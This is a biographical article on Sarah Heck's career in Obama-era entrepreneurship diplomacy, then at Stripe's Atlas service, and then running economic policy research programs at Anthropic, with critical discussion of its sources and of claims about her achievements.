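# Sarah Heck: a career from White House entrepreneurship policy and Stripe to Anthropic

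## Education and government work, to January 2017

Sarah Heck is an American policy official who heads public policy at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. She previously worked on public diplomacy and entrepreneurship in the Obama administration, then led entrepreneurship work at the payments company Stripe. Her experience before Anthropic was almost entirely outside AI.

Little has been published about Heck's years before 2017, and most of it is favorable to her. The sources are biographies from employers and conference organizers, one alumni profile, a magazine interview, some short press reports on her move to Stripe, and profile sites with LinkedIn-style job histories. Such biographies are usually based on the subject's own text, so several that agree may all come from one source. Aspen Ideas' *Sarah Heck* and Amigos de las Américas' *Sarah Heck*, for example, match almost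 word for word. None of these sources gives a start date for any of her government posts, so the dates suggested below are inferences from the history of the offices.

### Education and first jobs

Heck earned a bachelor's degree in government and politics at the University of Maryland and a Master of Science in Foreign Service, a professional degree for careers in international affairs, at Georgetown University. The Org's *Sarah Heck*, an entry on a site of company organization charts, gives the subject of her bachelor's degree. Georgetown University's *Alumni Spotlight*, published while she worked at the White House, confirms the master's degree and dates it to 2010. In that profile, Heck said she valued the program for practical skills such as writing policy memos quickly. She advised students to look beyond international affairs as well, to financial markets, technology, business practices,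 civil society and demography, because these all affect international politics.

Contacts Heck made in Washington as a student led to a job as research assistant to Chuck Hagel. Around the time she graduated, Hagel was a former senator teaching at Georgetown. He is listed as "Secretary" in Georgetown's profile, but he became secretary of defense only in 2013.

Heck held two other jobs before she entered government. According to Concordia's *Sarah Heck*, the fullest of the conference biographies, she was country director in Paraguay for Amigos de las Américas, a nonprofit that runs youth programs in Latin America. In Paraguay she created and managed projects in rural community development, youth entrepreneurship and youth leadership. She also worked at the consulting firm Kissinger McLarty Associates, supporting the international business of Fortune 500 companies. The Org adds the oil company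 Chevron, without a job title or date. None of the other biographies mentions Chevron, and the entry could refer to any kind of role, including a summer internship, or be a mistake.

### The State Department

Concordia lists four State Department posts, with the most senior first. If the list runs backwards in time, as such lists usually do, Heck began in the Bureau of Western Hemisphere Affairs, which handles relations with the countries of the Americas. That would fit her earlier experience running projects in Paraguay. There is no record of what she did at the bureau.

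Heck next worked in the Office of 21st Century Statecraft. "21st century statecraft" was Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's phrase for adding digital networks and new technology to the ordinary tools of diplomacy. *21st Century Statecraft*, a State Department web page from those years, gives examples that include mobile banking and the use of cell phones to monitor elections. Clinton spoke there of reaching the people behind such tools, "the innovators and entrepreneurs themselves", so entrepreneurs were already an audience for American diplomacy in the office where Heck worked.

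Her third post was special assistant to the Special Representative to Muslim Communities, working on strategies for countering violent extremism, or keeping people from being drawn into terrorist movements. She cannot have started before June 2009, when Farah Pandith became the first special representative. Pandith reported directly to Clinton, and the State Department's *Special Representative to Muslim Communities* described the task as engaging with Muslims around the world through individuals and organizations. Johnson's *A Broad Dialogue With Muslims Worldwide* reported that the purpose was to build relationships at all levels of society to counter extremism. Pandith left government at the end of January 2014, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Farah Pandith* (2015), so if Heck worked under her, the post falls within those four and a half years.

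Heck then became chief of staff of the Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs. The bureau runs educational, professional, cultural and sports exchanges between Americans and people of other countries, according to Georgetown University's *Marie Royce*, a biography of a later head of the bureau. Exchanges are a main instrument of public diplomacy, in which a government uses media and programs like these to reach foreign publics rather than foreign governments. Evan Ryan, who headed the bureau from 2013, linked exchanges directly to security in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, describing them as a way to build safer, more democratic and more prosperous societies.

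In *True Success Is Powered By the Strength of Human Relationships*, an interview with Zipkin for the magazine *Entrepreneur*, Heck said that a new boss at the State Department asked her to stay on during what she called "sort of a political transition." Heck agreed, and when the boss asked what she wanted in return, she said she really wanted to work for the National Security Council (NSC) and thought she had something to contribute. The NSC is the White House body that advises the president on foreign and security policy and coordinates the departments. A year and a half later, the boss got her an interview there. Heck told the story as advice, especially to women, to state a goal plainly to someone who can help.

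Heck did not name the boss, but it may plausibly have been Ryan. The State Department's *Evan Ryan* lists Ryan's first day at the bureau as September 26, 2013, in the year John Kerry succeeded Clinton. A year and a half later would be the spring of 2015. If this guess is right, Heck spent somewhat less than two years at the NSC and arrived when the entrepreneurship program was already well under way, which affects how much of it can be credited to her.

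### Entrepreneurship as foreign policy

Heck was Director for Global Engagement at the NSC. Georgetown described the post as overseeing the president's foreign policy and national security efforts in public diplomacy, youth engagement, and entrepreneurship and innovation. Concordia more cautiously said that she "worked on" global entrepreneurship policy, private sector engagement, youth demographics, and ways to give public diplomacy a larger role in national security.

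The entrepreneurship policy went back to Barack Obama's 2009 speech at Cairo University, where he promised a new partnership between the United States and the Muslim world. Three years later, the White House's *Entrepreneurship Is Critical Pillar of U.S. Global Engagement* justified the policy on the grounds that stable societies have to offer people a chance to pursue their aspirations, and that new businesses could provide that chance for millions of young people in the Middle East. By then the Arab uprisings had begun. Obama argued that a lack of opportunity can set off a revolution, and that democracy afterwards depends on broad, lasting growth, which needs entrepreneurs.

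In the White House's *Press Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications, Ben Rhodes*, held before the 2016 summit, Rhodes gave reporters a more tactical account. The administration had studied what foreign publics wanted to work on with the United States, and entrepreneurship consistently came at or near the top. Rhodes also wanted a positive program alongside counterterrorism, and presented entrepreneurs as an alternative to the ideology of ISIL, the Islamic State group. There was a commercial motive too, since growing economies abroad would buy American goods. Heck's earlier work countering extremism and her later work promoting entrepreneurship were therefore more closely related than they appear. Clinton had cited the same Cairo speech when explaining why Pandith's office was created.

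The centerpiece was the Global Entrepreneurship Summit (GES), a yearly meeting of entrepreneurs, investors and officials. Obama hosted the first in Washington in 2010. Later summits took place in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Morocco and Kenya, then at Stanford University in June 2016. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2013) lists over 3,000 participants from more than 100 countries at the Malaysian summit, while its *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives about 1,200 from 170 countries for Stanford.

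Entrepreneurs competed for places at the Stanford meeting and spent several days in panels, training and sessions where they pitched their companies to possible backers. The US government's contribution was to bring people together and make founders visible to investors and foundations. Rhodes stressed that it did not provide the money. Before the meeting, the State Department connected 150 women and young entrepreneurs with 150 investors and industry partners.

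A reporter on the call asked what evidence there was, after seven years, that any of this worked. Rhodes pointed to the 17,000 people who had attended, an entrepreneurship center that Malaysia opened after its summit, investments made around the Nairobi meeting, and new indices of how well countries' laws suit small business. Most of these examples show activity rather than results. Rhodes partly conceded this by adding that the biggest benefit would come from what participants later did with their new connections, which is hard for a government to measure.

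The second program enlisted well-known business people. At the 2013 summit the administration announced a committee of prominent entrepreneurs under the secretary of commerce, and in 2014 Obama launched the Presidential Ambassadors for Global Entrepreneurship (PAGE). Each ambassador mentored, spoke and traveled for the program, and led a "signature initiative". The Commerce Department's Minority Business Development Agency listed their work from the first year. Steve Case had toured 14 American cities by bus and invested about $1.5 million in startups, and Nina Vaca had gone to Ghana with Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker for two days of workshops. The agency also listed pledges, including one by Julie Hanna of the lending site Kiva to deliver $100 million in crowdfunded loans to 200,000 women and young entrepreneurs.

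The NSC was not responsible for running either program. Obama made both programs permanent in June 2016 through the White House's *Executive Order -- Global Entrepreneurship* (2016). He assigned PAGE to the Commerce Department, with a limit of 25 members on two-year terms, and made the State Department responsible for coordinating the government's part in the GES. The order gives the NSC staff only a consulting role in a separate effort to extend internet access. This fits how the NSC normally works, with its directors shaping policy and coordinating departments, while the departments hold the budgets and do the organizing.

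### "Lead advisor" to the president

Yeung (2017), in *Obama's Former Entrepreneurship Advisor Joins Payments Firm Stripe*, called Heck "the former lead advisor to President Obama on global entrepreneurship", but none of the biographies lists that post. Georgetown's biography, written while she held the job, gives her title as Director for Global Engagement, as do those from Concordia and Aspen Ideas. Directors at the NSC hold working-level policy posts, below senior directors and well below a deputy national security advisor such as Rhodes. The Org lists her as "Senior Director/Director", which might reflect a promotion, but no other biography gives the higher rank, so it is safer to leave it out.

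The phrase is easier to defend as a description of her subject. Heck told Zipkin about a briefing where several colleagues were going through an issue with Obama when he stopped them to hear from her "because she's the expert in this". She described this as her own mistake, because she felt she should have spoken up unprompted. This is only her recollection, but it suggests that she briefed the president in person and that others in the room regarded the subject as hers. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that she had "led global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy policy" at the NSC. That is a fair summary of her portfolio if "led" means that she was the lead within the NSC staff, since Pritzker, Rhodes and the State Department all had larger roles across the government.

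### The billion dollars

Heck's biggest claim for these years is that she secured commitments of "over $1 billion in new capital" for entrepreneurs around the world, from private companies as well as from governments in the United States and abroad. Business Insider quoted this from her LinkedIn profile in *$9 billion financial startup Stripe just hired Obama's entrepreneur expert*, but did not check it.

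The $1 billion figure first appears in official documents as a target. At the 2014 Marrakesh summit, the government set a goal of generating $1 billion in new private investment for entrepreneurs over three years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), from May 2015, repeated the goal, with a deadline at the end of 2017 and half the money meant for women and young people. *From Airbnb to KIND Snacks* (Brayton, 2015), a White House blog post on the same event as the fact sheet, presented the goal as new.

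In July 2015, Obama announced in Nairobi that new commitments already exceeded $1 billion. The goal was private investment, but the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) from that summit shows that the total included US government commitments. These came mostly through the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a federal agency that financed private projects abroad, and the aid agency USAID.

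| Who made the commitment | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Chase Bank Kenya | over $580 million | loans to small and medium businesses over three years |
| OPIC, for Equity Bank Group | up to $200 million | support for the bank's own lending |
| Global Entrepreneurship Network | $100 million | programs for entrepreneurs and the groups that support them |
| OPIC, with Goldman Sachs and the International Finance Corporation | $100 million | a memorandum to explore financing |
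| OPIC, Portfolio for Impact | $50 million | a two-year pilot for early-stage companies |
| USAID | $25 million | a guarantee behind a Deutsche Bank fund |
| Village Capital | $13.2 million | seed funding |
| Coca-Cola Africa Foundation | $4.5 million | life and business skills training |

The White House did not show how it reached its figure, but presumably it added up these eight items, which come to about $1.07 billion. Roughly $375 million of that is government money or guarantees, and some of the rest paid for training and support programs, which are "capital" only in a loose sense. More than half of the total was money that one Kenyan bank planned to lend.

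The Central Bank of Kenya put Chase Bank into receivership on April 7, 2016, less than nine months after the pledge, and ordered its liquidation in 2021, as it recounted in *Liquidation of Chase Bank Limited (In Receivership)*. Chase Bank may have made some of the promised loans before it collapsed, but it cannot have carried out the three-year lending program as announced.

Two days after Obama's announcement, Spark, the coalition formed to pursue the original target, was still aiming for $1 billion in private investment by the end of 2017, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *GEN Entrepreneurs' Organization Elumelu Foundation Join Forces to Spark Global Entrepreneurship* (2015). A year later, the Global Entrepreneurship Summit's *2016 GES Steering Committee* (2016) credited Spark with having "helped generate" more than $1 billion in private investment. The claim appears in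 a biography of the coalition's chair, which gives no breakdown of the figure. The 2016 fact sheet mentions a separate $1 billion in public finance for internet and communications projects.

Heck's wording is better supported than the steering committee's. She wrote of commitments and counted governments among those who made them, and both points match the Nairobi list. The list includes no foreign government, however, so either she was also counting other pledges or her phrase was loose. The fact sheets of 2015 and 2016 give no figure for money paid out against these pledges, so her claim should not be read as a billion dollars delivered. They also don't name Heck. If she did join the NSC in the spring of 2015, she arrived after the goal was set but in time to help collect the pledges for Nairobi. Her own profile is the only source for her personal share in that work.

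### Havana, March 2016

The best-known event of Heck's time at the NSC was Obama's visit to Cuba. Business Insider reported that, according to her LinkedIn profile, Heck helped arrange meetings with local entrepreneurs before the trip and helped lead the government's work with them afterwards. Yeung wrote only that Heck "played a part" in highlighting entrepreneurship during the trip, a modest claim that fits her job.

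The main meeting took place on March 21, 2016, in a Havana beer hall. Cuba had only recently allowed many people to run small businesses. Obama said that about half a million Cubans worked for themselves and that their businesses employed around a third of the workforce (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks to Entrepreneurs and a Question-and-Answer Session in Havana*, 2016). A barber from Old Havana described a street that had gone in three years from one self-employed person, himself, to 97 people. The designer Idania del Río mainly wanted to know what the new rules on imports and exports would be, and whether Cubans could own companies in the United States or sell there online.

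Obama promised that up to 15 young Cuban entrepreneurs would come to the United States for training, that Cubans would attend the GES for the first time, and that the head of the Small Business Administration would lead a business delegation to the island. Heck's profile refers to this kind of follow-up, though the sources do not tie her to any of these promises. Griffith (2016), in *Why President Obama Is Promoting Cuban Entrepreneurship*, noted that the authorities had arrested dozens of pro-democracy dissidents hours before Obama arrived in Cuba, and that the embargo, red tape and scarce internet access still hindered anyone starting a business.

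Griffith also listed the American guests, including Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder and chief executive. Stripe used the visit to extend Atlas, its service for setting up a US company from abroad, to Cubans. Collison was also a presidential ambassador, and the Department of Commerce's *Patrick Collison* (2016) counts the Cuban work toward his PAGE initiative. About ten months before the press reported Heck's hiring, then, Stripe was taking part in the policy she worked on. Yeung inferred from the Cuba trip that Heck and Stripe had a lasting relationship, which is reasonable, although no source describes how the job offer came about. His report appeared on January 20, 2017, the day Obama left office, and Heck was due to start at Stripe in February.

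## Entrepreneurship work at Stripe, 2017 to 2024

Stripe sells software that businesses use to take payments online. When a customer types a card number into a shop's website, Stripe collects the money and passes it to the shop's bank account, minus a fee. The brothers Patrick and John Collison founded the company in 2010, and it was worth about $9 billion when Heck arrived in February 2017. In 2023 it processed $1 trillion in payments, equivalent to about 1% of world GDP, according to its testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2024).

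Heck's job concerned a much smaller product, the company-formation service Atlas.

### How Atlas worked

Stripe launched Atlas in February 2016. John Collison told Rao (2016), in *Stripe Is Helping Foreign Entrepreneurs Set Up U.S. Businesses*, that founders in many developing countries lacked banking services and could not accept payments from customers abroad. Stripe could not sell them its usual product because it operated in only 23 countries and adding each new one took time. Atlas let these founders set up a company in a country where Stripe already operated.

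The service cost $500 and gave a founder a Delaware corporation, a US tax number, a US bank account, a Stripe account, and some tax and legal guidance. Stripe said in a March 2016 press release that about $400 of this went to fees that anyone incorporating in Delaware has to pay, so the company can't have earned much from sign-ups. It would gain later if the new businesses grew and kept processing their payments through Stripe.

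Taylor Francis, who led the Atlas project, mentioned one such customer in Business Insider's *$9 billion startup Stripe is automating the complicated process*, a Nigerian with a software company whose customers used to pay by bank wire. Wires are tolerable for a few large invoices but hopeless for a $20 monthly subscription. In early 2017, a founder in that position would have gone through roughly these steps:

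1. The founder gets an invitation, either from Stripe or from a partner such as a local startup incubator.
2. The founder fills in a short web form. Stripe checks that the business is not of a kind it prohibits, such as gambling or virtual currencies, and that a Delaware corporation suits it.
3. Stripe files the papers in Delaware and obtains the tax number. Without Atlas, the founder would have to find and hire an agent in Delaware to receive documents.
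4. Silicon Valley Bank opens an account in the company's name. Normally someone would have to walk into an American bank at least once, which for a Nigerian means a visa and a flight.
5. The founder connects the new Stripe account to the company's website. A customer in Germany, say, can now pay by card, and the money arrives in the American account.

The founder still has to move money home to pay local staff, and may owe taxes in both countries.

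Much of the work behind the web form was manual at first. Patrick McKenzie, a member of the Atlas team, told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that people at Stripe had been "pushing buttons on the fax machine" to incorporate companies. By May 2018 the team of about a dozen had automated much more of the work.

To illustrate the possible savings from Atlas, Villano (2016) described Donna Katz, an Australian who had spent more than $50,000 on paperwork and compliance for a wine exchange in California. The example probably overstates the savings, since some of that money presumably went toward complying with rules specific to selling wine, which a $500 incorporation service would not have handled.

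### Why Stripe wanted a former official

Atlas depended on government decisions more than most software does. American sanctions had kept it out of Cuba, for example, until the Obama administration let US banks open accounts for Cubans living on the island. Stripe announced its Cuban service the same week. Collison said in *Stripe Wants To Help Cuban Entrepreneurs Enter The Digital Age* (Rao, 2016) that a White House official had contacted the company about it in the preceding weeks, and Stripe also wrote that the White House had approached it. Neither account names the official, and although it could have been Heck, given her portfolio, there is no evidence for that.

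Stripe was already taking advice from people with government experience. Its advisory board for Atlas included Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, and Ben Lawsky, New York State's former chief financial regulator.

Atlas also needed partners to find customers. While it was open by invitation only, incubators, accelerators and investors could invite founders, and Stripe had 70 such partners by March 2016. (An accelerator is a short program that trains young companies and introduces them to investors.) Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator, offered Atlas to overseas companies in its Fellowship program, partly because a US bank account made it easier to collect revenue from American customers. Heck knew this kind of work with partners from the NSC.

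When Stripe hired Heck, Yeung reported that the company hoped she would bring Atlas to the attention of non-governmental organizations as well as startups. According to Business Insider, she was expected to travel the world helping startups and nonprofits get started with Stripe. This coverage mentions governments only as contacts Heck already had, not as partners Stripe was looking for. Billy Alvarado, Stripe's chief business officer, pointed to her "deep experience in building global entrepreneurship programs".

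### Two titles

Heck first led partnerships and external affairs for Atlas, though Concordia describes the job as "new markets and external affairs". Aspen Ideas lists her as head of entrepreneurship for Stripe in an undated biography. The label on her portrait there refers to the 2018 Aspen Ideas Festival, so she probably had the new title within about a year and a half of joining. Anthropic used the same title for her in 2026.

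The later title refers to Stripe as a whole, while the earlier ones mention only Atlas. The change may reflect a promotion, a wider job, or a better name for the same work. Heck did not run Atlas. Francis was in charge of it in April 2017, and a year later McKenzie told an interviewer that its manager was "a gentleman named Taylor".

In her interview with Zipkin, Heck called herself "an evangelist for entrepreneurs" who told the stories of people using Atlas. She said she built partnerships with accelerators, incubators and similar groups, and showed people outside the technology industry how they could support new businesses. She also wanted to make Stripe as international as possible. Her description doesn't mention lobbying or regulation, so this was a different kind of external affairs from her later policy work at Anthropic.

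### Talent and access

Heck's case for the work began with the claim that "talent is everywhere but opportunity and access isn't," and she wanted Stripe to be "the equalizer for entrepreneurs no matter where they are." If she is right, many capable people never start a company, or never sell beyond their own city, because they lack things that a founder in San Francisco takes for granted. Tools like Atlas can provide some of these, and people like Heck can make introductions.

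She called this a hypothesis that people at Stripe held, and it was the company's position before she arrived. When Stripe extended Atlas to Cuba in 2016, it wrote that people able to succeed as entrepreneurs exist everywhere and that the important tools should be available to all of them. The Obama administration had reasoned similarly about entrepreneurship abroad, so Heck could make much the same argument at Stripe as she had at the White House, although she now also had a product to promote.

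The first half of the claim is easy to accept. It is harder to say how much of the difference between founders in rich and poor countries comes from obstacles that a company like Stripe can remove. Heck did not claim that all of it does, and she acknowledged that there was still "a tough road out there".

Atlas removes real obstacles. McKenzie argued that incorporation paperwork does little to protect the public, because Delaware will give a corporation to anyone who fills in the right forms. The difficulty is finding out which forms those are. Atlas chose them for the founder, and also arranged a bank account and a way to accept card payments. McKenzie wanted founders to save their energy for harder questions, such as whom to start the company with and which market to enter. Founders also remained responsible for most legal and accounting problems. Stripe could give them general information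 and introduce them to professionals, but could not give formal advice.

Incorporating in Delaware helps startups somewhat in raising money, since investors are used to Delaware corporations and prefer them. But Carey reported in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* that only 2.2% of the Atlas startups that were at least six months old had raised funds within three months of incorporating, down from 3.1% the year before. Some of the others never wanted investors, and Carey suggests that software tools now let founders manage with less capital. The Atlas team knew early on that founders could have the right kind of company and still lack the money to build it. McKenzie once emailed every Atlas user offering to review applications to Y Combinator, and got more replies than he could comfortably handle.

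Owning an American company also does not give someone the right to live or work in the United States. A Nigerian founder could sell to American customers through Atlas but would still need a visa to visit them. Atlas could help a Cuban programmer sell software in Spain, but it did little for people whose customers were local, such as a barber in Havana. Stripe noted in its announcement about Cuba that less than 4% of the population was online and that hardly anyone had a credit card.

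Heck also said in the interview that founders who work hard for their teams tend to succeed because others want to help them, and that strong personal relationships often give people their edge. This further complicates the idea of an equalizer, because a $500 incorporation service can't provide those relationships. Her partnership work might, at least for founders who lived near an accelerator or could get into one, but it is much harder to extend to everyone.

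### How far Atlas reached

Within a month of the launch, businesses from more than 185 countries had applied to Atlas, though far fewer countries had users. Atlas then grew partly by serving new kinds of customers. It opened to founders in the United States in April 2017, according to Finextra's *Stripe opens up Atlas service to US startups* (2017). About a year later it added the limited liability company, a simpler form that suits small teams without investors, as McKenzie announced in *Stripe Atlas for LLCs*. Stripe's *Incorporate your startup*, the product's sales page, has the most recent figures.

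| Date | Countries | Companies or founders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | over 110 | thousands of startups | Yeung |
| April 2017 | 124 | thousands of entrepreneurs | Finextra |
| Late 2017 or early 2018 | 126 | thousands of business owners | Zipkin |
| About 2018 | over 130 | thousands of founders | McKenzie |
| 2024 | 158 | not given | Carey |
| 2025 | 169 | 23,000 new companies, one in five Delaware C corporations | Carey |
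| September 2026 | not given | over 170,000 founders in all, one in four new Delaware C corporations | Stripe |

All of these numbers come from Stripe, directly or through the press. The country counts are a poor measure of scale, since a single founder is enough to add a country. The early counts appear to cover everyone who had used Atlas up to that point, while those for 2024 and 2025 seem to cover only that year's new companies, so the rows do not form a single series. By 2025, 56% of Atlas startups were based in the United States, which makes the later growth weaker evidence that founders abroad gained access.

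The figures for 2025 and 2026 are from after Heck left Stripe. The earlier ones are from her time there, but they don't measure the effect of her work. Atlas already had users in more than 110 countries before she joined, and the product changes in 2017 and 2018 would have brought in customers whoever ran partnerships. Stripe has not published how many founders came through partners she recruited, which would be the most useful number for judging her contribution.

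### Outside roles

While at Stripe, Heck advised the Obama Foundation on international entrepreneurship and youth programs, two of the subjects she had worked on at the NSC. She had started in this role by the time of the Zipkin interview. The later biography from Amigos de las Américas describes the role in the past tense but gives no end date. None of the biographies mentions a specific program she shaped or how much time she spent in the role.

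The Org also lists Heck as a "Founding Operator" at Coalition Operators, though she is not one of the four founders named in Dealroom's *Coalition Operators*. Coalition combines a small investment fund with a network of "operators", people who hold senior jobs at companies rather than professional investors. Coalition says it connects these operators with young startups so that they can become shareholders. Its first fund had $12.5 million and invested about $200,000 at a time, enough for around 60 companies.

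The title seems to mean early membership in the network. The Org's *Amy Sezak*, for instance, lists it for a communications executive at Yelp, who took it on in May 2022 alongside a full-time job. Heck's role was probably similar and may date from about the same time, though her entry gives no start date. It would have given her some connection to startup funding, which Atlas mostly did not provide.

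### The later years at Stripe

The date Heck left Stripe has not been published. The Org lists her as starting at Anthropic in June 2024, which is the best available latest date for her departure. Anthropic's short account of her career goes straight from Stripe to Anthropic, so she may have moved directly, but it does not rule out a gap.

Almost everything known about Heck's work at Stripe comes from her first year and a half there, though she may have stayed for more than seven years. There are no known interviews, articles or speeches by her between 2019 and her move to Anthropic, and the biographies add only her title, head of entrepreneurship.

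## Running policy programs at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2025

Heck then joined Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 because they believed powerful AI would be safer if people concerned with safety developed it first. She started in June 2024, according to The Org, the only source for that date, which lists her on the policy team without a title. A year later, reporters called her head of policy programs and partnerships. She may have held that post from the start, but the earliest public record of her work at the company is from February 2025.

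### What the job involved

Heck's job lay between lobbying and research. She offered outside researchers money, data and software, and brought them together with policymakers. The work was close to what she had done before, when she worked on summits for entrepreneurs at the NSC and recruited accelerators as partners at Stripe.

The work was also meant to give Anthropic influence. When Anthropic advertised for a manager in the same function, it sought someone to "enhance Anthropic's policy brand and influence in Washington and beyond". The manager would build ties with think tanks and universities, stage events, show officials how Claude works, and present the company's economic research to a wider policy audience. The advertisement is undated and describes a more junior post, so it may not match Heck's duties closely. Still, it suggests the function differed from lobbying more in its methods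 than in its purpose. Economists can do good research under such an arrangement, but they have reason to ask who chooses the questions and who holds the data.

### The Economic Index

The data came mainly from the Anthropic Economic Index, which began measuring the kinds of work people use Claude for in February 2025. The founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2025), based its main results on a million conversations from one week in December 2024. Claude first screened out conversations unrelated to any occupation, then matched each of the others to one task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 20,000 tasks by occupation. Because that list was too long for Claude to process at once, it chose first among 12 broad groups, then among narrower ones, and finally picked a single task. For example, a conversation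 in which someone pasted in a broken Python script would add one to the count for a debugging task, and the researchers would divide that count among the occupations that share the task.

Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks. The researchers classed 43% of conversations as automation, where Claude does the task with little human involvement, and 57% as augmentation, where the user works alongside it, learns from it or has it check something. When they reviewed 150 conversations by hand, they judged 86% of the task labels acceptable.

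None of this measures jobs or wages. If programmers finish their work twice as fast with Claude, their employer might dismiss half of them or keep them all and build twice as much software, and the count of conversations could look the same either way. The paper acknowledges that its data did not show what users did with Claude's answers, that users of other companies' models may behave differently, and that a request for a basic omelette recipe does not come from a professional cook. The study also left out businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software.

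Anthropic's usage data alone could not show effects on employment, so a study it published in March 2026 combined the data with a government household survey. The study compared workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers in occupations that had no measurable exposure. Unemployment had not risen systematically in the exposed group since late 2022, though the method could have missed an effect smaller than about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result was barely statistically significant, and some of them may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

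Heck is the sixth of 15 authors on the founding paper. The list of contributions names other people for the design, the programming and most of the analysis. It includes Heck only in a closing sentence, which says that everyone else helped with "framing, experiments, analysis, figures, or other efforts". Given her job, she most likely helped with framing. She kept some connection with the research afterwards. Tamkin and McCrory thanked her in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), as did Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (January 2026).

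### The Becker Friedman partnership

Anthropic's first announced partnership around the Index was with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics. Anthropic promised the institute's economists access to the business version of Claude, training in using it for research, and online workshops on how the company measures AI's economic effects. The economists could study how AI changes productivity in different sectors, how tasks and required skills shift within occupations, and which groups gain or lose. The announcement includes no grant money or access to the conversations themselves.

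Heck explained the partnership by saying that the Index was a foundation, but that "maximizing its research value requires expertise from economists" who understand labor markets, productivity and policy. This was a sensible division of labor, because Anthropic could count conversations but needed other people's methods and data to learn what the counts meant for workers.

The undated announcement probably dates from the spring of 2025, because it mentions the Index but not the larger program that followed in June. It lists Heck as "Head of Policy, Programs and Partnerships". The first comma is probably a mistake, since Anthropic's head of policy that year was its co-founder Jack Clark.

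The two sides already knew each other. Handa and colleagues had thanked Benjamin Krause, the institute's executive director, and the Chicago economist Anders Humlum for comments on early findings. Humlum then appeared with Alex Tamkin, who had proposed the Index, at a public discussion on April 15, 2025, which the Becker Friedman Institute lists in *AI, the Economy, and Public Policy*.

### The Economic Futures Program

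On June 27, 2025, Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program, the largest project publicly linked to Heck in this job. Anthropic said the program would provide grants and other support for outside research, hold forums for developing policy proposals, and expand the Index so that researchers could follow changes over time.

Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, and asked recipients to present their findings within six months. It planned 20 to 50 awards, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, which would have cost at most $2.5 million in cash. Heck told TechCrunch (2025) that the work "doesn't necessarily have to be peer-reviewed". Peer review in economics can take years, and by then a study of how people used a 2025 model would mostly be of historical interest. Without it, though, fewer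 people check the results before policymakers see them.

Anthropic also invited two- or three-page policy proposals with ideas that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. The best would be presented at symposia in Washington in September and London in November. Heck wanted the proposals to go "beyond labor", to questions such as how new jobs arise, which skills keep their value, and what happens to tax revenue if businesses start creating value differently. She also told Albergotti that she would like the program to be as "politically agnostic" as possible.

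Albergotti asked her how existing statistics could reveal much about the effects of future AI tools. Heck answered that so many people already used AI that datasets from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, LinkedIn and others might contain traces of its effects, if researchers looked hard enough. She added that researchers could also work out how to measure larger effects before they arrived. Her second point is stronger, because a measure set up in advance provides a baseline. Anthropic later gave much the same reason for its March 2026 study.

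### "Predetermined outcomes" and Amodei's forecast

Heck told TechCrunch that discussion of AI's economic effects should rest on evidence and "not have predetermined outcomes or views". A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Asked whether the program was meant to find ways of limiting job losses, Heck said the main goal was "to figure out what is actually happening". She said that if jobs were disappearing, people should meet to discuss mitigation, and if the economy was growing enormously, policymakers should discuss what to do with that growth.

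The two positions are compatible because Amodei was predicting what might happen by 2030, while Heck was describing how to study what had happened so far. People who expect large job losses and people who are unsure about them both have good reason to fund early measurement. But Anthropic chose the grant recipients, and applicants knew what its chief executive expected. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had said that same week that his company saw no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale, and that he hoped Amodei would take an evidence-based approach.

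Anthropic has published findings that fit poorly with the forecast, which is a fair test of Heck's statement. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June, and that he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, compared this with Amodei's changing statements. In May 2026 Amodei had suggested that workers might become far more productive at whatever AI could not do. In June he again warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". McCrory's findings weaken the early part of the original forecast but can't settle it, since the five years run until May 2030.

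By September 2026, the company's research had moved closer to Heck's position than to Amodei's. Anthropic published three scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, ranging from one about as large as the internet's to growth of 15% a year with very high unemployment, and did not say which was most likely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*).

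### From small grants to a $200 million fund

Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted the Washington symposium, where Amodei called for urgent thinking about how to share the wealth that AI creates. The London School of Economics hosted the second on November 5, 2025. According to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities needed to maximise AI's economic benefits* (2025), McCrory presented the latest Index findings there, and participants discussed labor markets, taxation and social insurance, and how well governments can measure AI's effects.

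Between the two events, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which contains nine groups of policy ideas. Most came from the symposium, independent researchers or the company's council of economic advisers.

| Scenario | Effect on workers | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly any | possibly modest | grants for on-the-job training; tax breaks for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centers and power |
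| Moderate | measurable wage declines and job losses | aid for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast | dramatic job losses and rising inequality | public funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low-rate tax on business wealth |

Anthropic said that these were not necessarily its own positions, though it had long campaigned for faster permits, which would help it build data centers. The company chose what went on the list, but it included taxes on AI that would cut its own revenue and said they deserved serious study.

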